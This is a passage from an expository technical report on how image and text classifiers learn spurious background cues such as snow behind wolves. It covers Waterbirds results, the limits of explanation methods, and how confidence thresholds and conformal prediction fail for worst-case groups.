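"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, all taken from internet discussion groups. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held out from training. LIME, the paper's method for explaining predictions, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would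 give 50%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%.

After seeing explanations of both classifiers side by side, 89% of people who weren't experts in machine learning chose the better one, according to the slides by Singh and colleagues. The worse classifier relied on header words, an accidental shortcut in data that many researchers had used, so this result is better evidence for LIME's usefulness than the wolf experiment. But the participants could compare the flawed classifier with a sounder one, and header words look obviously out of place in a debate about religion.

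Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one label, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the feature to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that label. They didn't test LIME, but they covered three common types of explanation:

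- Heat maps, including SmoothGrad.
- TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes.
- A ranking of the training images by their influence on an answer.

When the researchers knew what they were looking for, the heat maps did highlight the hospital tag in faulty classifiers. But they also highlighted the tag in sound classifiers that ignored it. On the dog photographs, maps from sound classifiers scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag. Unrelated photographs score below 0.005 on the same measure. None of the maps reliably showed when a classifier depended on the blurred background.

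In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
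| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject a faulty classifier, and only when they had received a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped people without a warning, who rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who gave it might still release the classifier.

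These results are compatible with the success of Grad-CAM on the wolves and huskies. Colin and colleagues used photographs in which the snow was easy to see, and half of the answers they showed were mistakes. A developer testing a new classifier on ordinary data might see hardly any mistakes and never examine an image that contains the spurious feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

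A user who doesn't know which images to examine can look at many explanations together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for many images into clusters so that a user can see the different strategies a classifier has learned. The method depends on the heat maps reflecting what the classifier learned.

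Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that five common heat map methods did this poorly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of training photographs. In the first set, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third set had no watermarks.

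The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark as a shortcut. They scored 92 out of 100 at ranking dogs above cats on photographs with the same bias, and 79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals (chance is 50). But the heat maps gave the watermark about twice the importance of an average part of the photograph in all three versions, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a test photograph had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the watermark's measured importance, while whether it had been useful or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%.

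The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use a network at all. So a highlighted watermark or patch of bright snow doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. LIME and Occlusion may be less prone to this error because they measure how the score changes when part of the image disappears, but Clark and colleagues didn't test them.

Another approach is to look for the source of a shortcut in the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a model's answer to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps miss.

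### Testing a suspected shortcut

Researchers can also treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) does this with a classifier that has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two similar breeds of sled dog. The explanations suggested that the classifier was using grass and human heads to tell the breeds apart. The researchers then pasted a person into a corner of each of 60 photographs. The average score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, but only to 0.342 when they pasted in a blank patch instead, so the person had an effect beyond covering part of the picture. Unlike the wolf classifier, this one wasn't trained to have a particular bias. However, its scores were low, so this isn't an example of a confident error.

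Concept-based methods such as TCAV rely on a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept such as "horse" in a network's internal features, and the probe can learn a shortcut too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts in the usual way, then trained a second probe for each concept without any examples of it. The second probe for horses, for instance, learned from pictures without horses that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing them. Those pictures presumably share surroundings common in pictures of horses, such as fields and fences.

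The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and those trained without examples of the concept averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe with good accuracy may therefore be detecting a concept's usual surroundings instead of the concept itself. This matters for the dog classifier study, where TCAV was the only method that led people to reject a faulty classifier.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover shortcuts in text classifiers by chance or intuition. They argue that a claim about why a model gives an answer should be possible to disprove, hold up when others repeat the analysis, and predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

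*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) comes close to this standard without requiring anyone to name the shortcut in advance. A language model reads training examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes a short program to detect each one. The method keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label and confirms the association on separate data. Another language model then rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's score for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

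The method found ten patterns in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. In one of the strongest patterns, pairs with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other were much more common among contradictions, but neither model relied on it. Finding a spurious feature in the training data therefore doesn't show that a classifier uses it.

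Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on classifiers that detect whether a film review is positive. Words such as "excellent" are part of what makes a review positive, so they aren't spurious, and the test correctly flagged none of the 13 patterns as shortcuts. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, the correct label was unchanged in 94.

The method only finds patterns that a short program can detect, so it misses differences in topic or style. Rewriting a sentence can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect may be too large. Because researchers had already published MNLI's main biases, the language model that proposed the patterns may have read about them. Finding a shortcut that nobody had reported would be stronger evidence that the method works without help from earlier reports.

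## How backgrounds come to count as evidence

Classifiers learn only some of the spurious patterns in their training data. They often learn to use backgrounds because the background helps identify the subject in most photographs. Ordinary training can't distinguish backgrounds that will remain useful from those that won't.

### What makes a feature spurious

Snow is a spurious feature because it doesn't make an animal a wolf, even if it predicts the label well. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, belongs to the thing being classified. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes spurious correlations as misleading rules of thumb that work for most training examples but not all.

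Spurious features are easy to confuse with some other problems, and with something that isn't a problem:

- Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, as when someone labels a wolf "husky". A spurious feature needs no wrong labels. All 20 photographs in the wolf and husky experiment had correct labels.
- Data leakage means that information from the test set gets into training, as in the brain-scan study when patients could overlap. Keeping the training and test sets apart doesn't remove a spurious feature, because snow can go with wolves in both.
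- Useful context is a background that keeps predicting the label when people use the classifier. A small blurred object beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, and a classifier that uses the keyboard will usually be right.

Useful context is the hardest of these to separate from a spurious feature, since you can't tell from one photograph which of the two it contains. The difference depends on where people use the classifier. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) defines spurious features as those whose relationship to the label changes from one environment to another.

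### When snow is good evidence

Suppose wolves really do live in snow, and the training distribution has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. Snow is then 19 times as common behind a wolf as behind a husky, so a snowy background alone makes the odds 19 to 1 in favor of "wolf".

Now take a photograph of an animal on snow whose shape is four times as common among huskies as among wolves. Assume that the two clues are independent given the species, which means that a wolf with a husky-like shape is as likely to stand on snow as any other wolf, and likewise for huskies. The odds then multiply:

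(19/1) × (1/4) = 19/4

Odds of 19 to 4 equal a probability of 19/23, or 83%. In logits, snow adds 2.94 (the natural logarithm of 19) to the gap in favor of "wolf", and the shape subtracts 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). That leaves a gap of 1.56, which softmax converts to the same 83%.

This score is correct for the training distribution, where 19 of every 23 such photographs show wolves. But in a place where snow is unrelated to species, only the animal's shape is evidence, and the correct score is 20%. The classifier still gives 83%. The table shows the correct score for several places.

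| Wolves on snow | Huskies on snow | Odds for "wolf" from snow and shape | Correct score for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 to 4 | 83% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 1 to 16 | 6% |

In every row, the score reflects how well the input fits learned patterns, but it reflects the chance of being right only in the first row.

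Even in the first row, the average hides a group on which the classifier does very badly. Imagine 1,000 training photographs, half of each species, and suppose the shape points to the correct species 80% of the time. Snow is the stronger clue, so the classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf and every other animal a husky. It gets 950 photographs right, compared with 800 for a classifier that used only shape, but it gets all 25 huskies on snow wrong. The 20 whose shape points to a husky receive a "wolf" score of 83%, and the five whose shape points to a wolf receive 98.7%. These scores are perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 photographs.

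If half the animals of each species then appear against snow, the same classifier is right only 50% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. The shape-only classifier is still right 80% of the time. The two are equally accurate when 80% of the animals appear against the usual background for their species.

So using snow isn't a mistake for someone who is sorting more photographs from the same source and cares about the total number of errors. It becomes a mistake if the link between snow and species weakens enough, or if errors on huskies in snow matter more than other errors. At a sled-dog kennel in winter, snow is behind every animal, so it carries no information about the species, and nearly every "wolf" answer would be wrong.

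Fokoué states the general point as a theorem. A classifier that uses features whose link to the label changes between environments will do worse in some environment than one that uses only stable features. The first part of the proof follows almost directly from the definition, since it picks an environment where the link has changed. In the more useful part, Fokoué shows that minimizing average loss in a single environment does not discourage the use of an unstable feature, because the feature lowers the loss there. To avoid such features, someone has to supply data from a second environment or knowledge about wolves and snow.

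### Training data with no exceptions

In the worked example, the huskies on snow limit how much the classifier relies on snow. Each one increases the loss when snow pushes its score toward "wolf", and the loss is lowest when snow contributes 2.94 to the gap.

The training set of the 2016 experiment had no such exceptions, since every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The next table compares the two cases, with losses from a classifier that uses snow alone to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column adds the shape clue for a husky-like animal on snow.

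| Snow's contribution to the gap | Average loss with 5% exceptions | Average loss with no exceptions | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.313 | 40% |
| 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.051 | 83% |
| 6 | 0.302 | 0.0025 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.00005 | 99.98% |

If the training photographs include exceptions to the link between snow and wolves, increasing the weight on snow lowers the loss at first and then raises it. If there are no exceptions, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the photographs set no limit on the weight. The final score then depends on when the developers stop training and whether they penalize large weights, which are choices unrelated to wolves.

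Information from outside the training set can make up for the missing exceptions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method for networks that learned from images and text. The method first uses synthetic images to make a network's features less sensitive to backgrounds, and only then trains the network on the real task. In a bird collection, the paper reports more than 90% accuracy on the group the network classified least accurately, although the training set contained no birds on the wrong background.

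### The Waterbirds test

That bird collection is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and the rest in a forest, while 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest and the rest on water. These are the same proportions as in the wolf example. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. In the test set, half of the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land.

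They took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it in the ordinary way for 300 passes through the training photographs, after which it classified every one correctly. On test photographs, weighted to match the training proportions, it was right 97.3% of the time, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The network had fitted the 56 exceptions in the training set without learning enough from them to recognize new ones reliably.

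The exact figure varies with the training settings. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) reports 98.1% accuracy on average and 76.8% on the worst group for ordinary training.

The background may not explain the whole gap. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, which could also lead a network to answer "landbird" when it is uncertain. A test of CLIP avoids this problem because CLIP can classify images without training on Waterbirds. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with captions, and it can classify an image by picking the label whose text fits best. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Accuracy was lower for both kinds of bird on the mismatched background, which a general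 preference for "landbird" can't explain.

Like the wolf experiment, these results support premise 4, about backgrounds that predict the label. They are accuracies, so they don't show how high the confidence scores were on the misclassified birds.

### Why networks lean on backgrounds

In the worked example, snow was the better clue. Networks can also favor a background when the core feature would have been enough.

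One reason networks learn to use backgrounds as evidence is that backgrounds are often easier to detect than the animal. A network can recognize snow from a bright patch almost anywhere in the lower part of a photograph, but to recognize a wolf's head it has to combine edges in a particular arrangement, at any size and from any angle. Networks tend to learn simple features rather than complicated ones that predict the label equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias.

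The Waterbirds results fit this account. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after 300 passes. The network seems to have learned the background first and more about the birds later, although the surplus of landbirds probably contributed to the low early accuracy on the worst group too.

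The size of a feature also matters. Suppose that snow and shape each separate all the training photographs perfectly, but snow changes the network's features three times as much as shape does. Soudry and colleagues showed that in linear classifiers, the proportions between the weights settle on the combination that separates the examples with the smallest overall weights. Here, that combination gives snow three times the weight of shape. Since the snow feature is also three times as large, snow contributes nine tenths of the gap between logits. If a wolf on snow has a gap of 6, a husky on snow has a gap of 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8 in favor of "wolf", because its shape counts against "wolf". This gives "wolf" a score of 99.2%. A classifier that used shape alone would have classified this photograph and all the training photographs correctly.

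Another mechanism, called gradient starvation, slows the learning of shape once the network can classify most of the photographs by their snow. With cross-entropy loss, the strength of an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the score of its true label. At the start of training, the score is 0.5, so this factor is also 0.5. Once snow alone produces a gap of 3, the score is 0.953 and the factor falls to 0.047, about a tenth of its initial value. At a gap of 6, it is about 0.0025. The photographs still contain information about the animal's shape, but training on them now barely adjusts the weights to use it. In a deep network, the layers that would have to develop a good shape feature receive the same weak signal.

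Larger networks can rely more on backgrounds under some conditions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested a standard way to protect rare groups, which gives their examples extra weight in training so that every group counts equally toward the loss. The method worked only for models too small to fit all the training examples.

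On Waterbirds, the study varied the size of a simple classifier on top of a fixed network. The best version used 90 features and had an error of 26.6% on the worst group. Versions large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks that fitted every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. But average error fell as the models grew. When training gave no extra weight to small groups, the worst group did badly at every size, so the study doesn't show that making an ordinarily trained network larger harms the worst group.

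Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorize. Among the 1,000 photographs in the wolf example, a rule based on snow leaves 50 exceptions and a rule based on shape leaves 200. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorizing the exceptions, and training tends to favor the rule that leaves fewer to memorize. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so if they count heavily toward the loss, it has to use shape.

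The researchers tested this on 3,000 artificial examples so they could set the strength of each clue. When 90% of the examples were in the majority groups and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the core feature, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. When all groups were equally large, or when the spurious feature contained only noise, larger models did better on the worst group.

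### Camera traps, swapped backgrounds and X-rays

Pasted birds might be unusually hard for a network, so it helps to test on unedited photographs too. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when an animal sets them off. Each camera's background therefore hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained an Inception network on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken at those locations on other days and on photographs from nine new locations in the same region. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

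| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't account for the difference. But lighting and camera angle changed along with the backgrounds, and the error still more than doubled after cropping had removed most of the scenery. The experiment shows how badly a classifier can do in a new place, but the background is probably only part of the reason.

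Beery and colleagues also show the output of a commercial image service for three pictures of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service gave "cow" a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", both with scores above 0.9, but not "cow". Those labels were correct, so the service missed the cows without making a confident error.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by swapping them in ImageNet photographs. In one set, each object got a background from another picture with the same label. In the other, the background came from a picture chosen at random. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures only the background's effect. Models misclassified objects because of mismatched backgrounds, and they could classify many pictures from the background alone.

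Medical images can contain similar clues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues for the danger that a pneumonia classifier will rely on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. A token can predict pneumonia if it reveals where the X-ray was taken. Suppose 30% of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 3% at another, and the two hospitals use different tokens. The odds of pneumonia are then about 14 times as high for an X-ray with the first hospital's token as for one with the second's, whatever the lungs look like.

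The resulting scores could be well calibrated across the two hospitals, which makes this a hard case, like the wolves that live in snow. But a doctor wants to know what the lungs show. If she already takes into account how common pneumonia is at her hospital, she would count that fact twice by using a score influenced by the token. At a third hospital, the token might be unrelated to how common pneumonia is.

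### Tests on newer models

The studies above mostly concern old networks. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, November 2026) tested 35 image models, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and CLIP. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted objects from 918 categories. Earlier studies had mostly compared matching backgrounds with mismatched ones, but this one ranked every pairing of object and background by how much the object's label differs from the background's original label, using the average of ten classifiers' weights.

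All 35 models became less accurate as the difference grew, losing 9 to 19 percentage points between the most similar and the most different pairings. The decline persisted when the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, but its shape changed when they measured difference using distances based on word meanings.

Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on a plain or noisy background than for the original photographs, so the models benefit from context, though they rely mainly on the object. When shown backgrounds without any object, six representative models chose the missing object's label 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. On a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the background.

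Bersch and colleagues also examined one Vision Transformer, which combines the results from its patches into a summary before producing an answer. In some of its errors, many individual patches indicated the correct object, but the final answer was still wrong. Using the patches to reorder the candidate answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the images they had used to develop the method. These errors resemble the husky on snow, where evidence from the shape is present but outweighed. Most of the decline, however, came from images in which few patches detected the object.

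Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a photograph contained a given object. For each object, they searched for the surrounding item that affected the answers most, such as a bird feeder for "bird". The table gives results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The study's revised version includes Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026.

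| Model | Object present, cue present: found | Object present, cue absent: found | Object absent, cue present: falsely reported | Object absent, cue absent: falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The method picks the most influential cue for each object, so a typical cue would produce smaller differences than these. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the object's size. But when a cue makes models predict an object that isn't there, it can't be working only by making a real object easier to see.

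In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept the photographs the same and changed the questions. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture but unexpected there. For other pictures, they asked about objects that would have suited the scene but were absent. On 50 ordinary questions, GPT-5 had a perfect F1 score of 100, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false reports. On the 50 replacements, it scored 60.8, and three other models scored about 58.

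Fifty questions is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the replacements to be difficult. On their full test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. That test also favored hard cases, because GPT-5 itself had picked out the present objects that seemed out of place, judging from a list of the larger objects in each scene, and CLIP had picked out the absent objects that fitted best. Small objects were the hardest, but GPT-5 also found only 84.3% of the large ones, compared with 94.3% on an ordinary test.

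### How many errors come from backgrounds

A test designed to mislead a model shows that backgrounds can cause errors, but not how often they do. CounterAnimal, a collection of real photographs, seemed to show how often. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it has photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass, and CLIP does significantly worse on the photographs with uncommon surroundings.

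Two later studies dispute that the backgrounds explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal. A gap between the two sets remained, so the animals themselves must differ in some way that makes one set harder.

In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi examined CLIP's errors one by one. They hid groups of similar patches to find the part of the image that mattered most for each wrong answer, then checked whether that part was on the object or in the background. The background caused 6.7% of errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet. Confusion between similar categories, such as jaguar and cheetah, accounted for 60.4% and 46.6%.

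These shares may be too low. In the worked example, both snow and shape affect the score. If the most important region lies on the object, the method attributes the error to the object, even if the classifier would have identified it correctly against a different background. Agarwal and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this matters. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of surroundings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Some categories lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. The editing may have damaged some objects, so the background alone probably accounts for less than the 24-point drop.

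The figures also measure different things. Most ImageNet photographs show objects in ordinary places, where the background usually points to the right label. The background can therefore strongly affect the score for every photograph yet cause few mistakes, as long as the objects stay in their usual surroundings.

Yang and colleagues searched for spurious cues among GPT-4o's errors on ordinary image questions and found few clear cases. GPT-4o made a first selection from 11,225 errors, and human reviewers then attributed 194 to a spurious cue. The researchers generated pictures with and without each cue and kept the 124 cases in which accuracy differed by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. These counts are a lower limit on the number of errors caused by spurious cues, because the filter was strict and GPT-4o may have missed many of its own shortcuts.

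On those 124 questions, all 15 models tested did worse than random guessing, partly because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 50.0% of the questions about them, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. Only some of the cues were backgrounds, while others were things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, or the most eye-catching part of the scene. Training one model to resist the cues lowered its overall performance by 14%, which suggests the cues had been helping it elsewhere.

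### Model size and training data

The 2020 finding about large models doesn't fully apply to models like CLIP, which learn from captions and then classify new images without further training. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of these models on UrbanCars, a set of images in which a car appears with two misleading clues. For instance, a pickup truck might be on a city street beside a traffic light. Model size correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but at only 0.05 with accuracy on the worst-performing group in UrbanCars.

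In 26 comparisons that changed only the size of the image network, the larger version was better on ImageNet 25 times. Size had no consistent effect on UrbanCars, where the larger version was better 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points on the worst group. *From What to How* (2025) found a clearer benefit from size on an easier task, where larger versions of CLIP were better at separating real members of a category from images that contained only a misleading cue.

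Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

Training data made a more consistent difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages cover different networks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. But when only the training data changed, models trained on larger and better-filtered collections also tended to do better.

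## Confidence on images whose background misleads

Most studies of misleading backgrounds report accuracy but not confidence scores. Mistaking a husky on snow for a wolf would do little harm if the classifier gave "wolf" a low score, because a user could have a person check every low-scoring answer. This safeguard fails if the score stays high when the background misleads the classifier.

### Abstaining below a threshold

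A selective classifier answers only when its confidence score reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how this affects the worst group in five datasets. Average accuracy rose with the threshold in all five.

| Collection | Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
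|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in portraits | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the classifier was more likely to be wrong about the worst group when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube in X-rays. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

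A hypothetical example shows how a threshold can do harm. The gap between the two logits counts as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and the classifier abstains on the cases closest to zero. In this example, the values follow a bell curve centered on 3 for 95% of the photographs and one centered on −1 for the other 5%, the worst group. Both curves have a standard deviation of 2.

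| Lowest score the classifier answers with | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no abstentions) | 90% | 31% |
| 88% | 97% | 18% |
| 98% | 99% | 9% |

Most of the worst group's values are negative, and its few right answers lie mainly just above zero. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including the bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower.

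They also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. In the example, the imaginary classifier would get 60% of its answers on the worst group right at the middle threshold, instead of 18%. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than their imaginary counterparts. Computing confidence differently, by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave similar results.

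This is the most direct evidence so far for premise 5, that the score can stay high when the background points to the wrong label. In these collections, the worst groups had a disproportionate number of confident errors. However, only Waterbirds involves backgrounds, and its result was milder than CelebA's. The worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds started above 50%, rose a little as the threshold increased, and then fell.

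Abstention can also hurt small groups because, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. Members of a small group rarely get an answer if their scores are low, and they get wrong answers if a spurious feature keeps their scores high. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that handing uncertain cases to people is far from neutral.

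Better confidence scores may help. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, based the decision to abstain on a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the same data. Their scores consistently beat existing ones when the mix of inputs changed. But average accuracy also improved in every test by Jones and colleagues, so an overall gain doesn't show what happens to the worst group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting results by group and checking the confidence scores themselves for spurious correlations.

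Such a check is still needed when a model's expected calibration error (ECE) is low. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) found that language models with lower ECE tended to rely more on shortcuts.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can list several possible labels. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the list so that it contains the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. The simplest version works as follows:

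1. Run the trained classifier on labeled photographs that it didn't train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each photograph, record 1 minus the score of the true label.
3. Sort these numbers. With 99 photographs and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, list every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, a label needs a score of at least 0.3 to be listed. A photograph with scores of 0.95 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "husky" gets the list {wolf}. One with scores of 0.65 and 0.35 gets {wolf, husky}, so the user can see that the classifier hasn't narrowed the answer to one label.

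Coverage is the share of cases whose list contains the true label, though in work on abstention it means the share of cases the classifier answers. If the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad classifier, because its lists are longer.

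Aaron Roth pointed out at the Army workshop that the 90% is an average over all cases, so the method can fail for everyone in a small group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions of how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure are right for 95% of all patients.

Patients would prefer 95% coverage for someone exactly like them. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If no two patients are exactly alike, the calibration set contains nobody with this patient's exact measurements, so the drug could work differently for such a patient and the set would not show it. A method that allows for every such possibility has to give ranges of infinite average length. Similarly,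 a method that predicts labels has to include each label in its list at least 95% of the time, whatever the photograph shows.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, namely 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. One crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all cases can then be misses, so even if every miss fell in one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup would still have 95% coverage. But this makes the ranges very wide, and they prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every possible subgroup of that size. Smaller subgroups require even wider ranges. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every subgroup of 2.5% would take an overall target of 99.75%.

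The result leaves room for guarantees about subgroups that someone chooses in advance, just as multicalibration does.

### Waterbirds on land

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) measured how badly the average guarantee can fail when backgrounds mislead. They tested four networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, training each network's last layer in five ways and always aiming for 90% coverage. For Waterbirds, they drew calibration and test sets that each contained 2.5% waterbirds on land and 2.5% landbirds on water.

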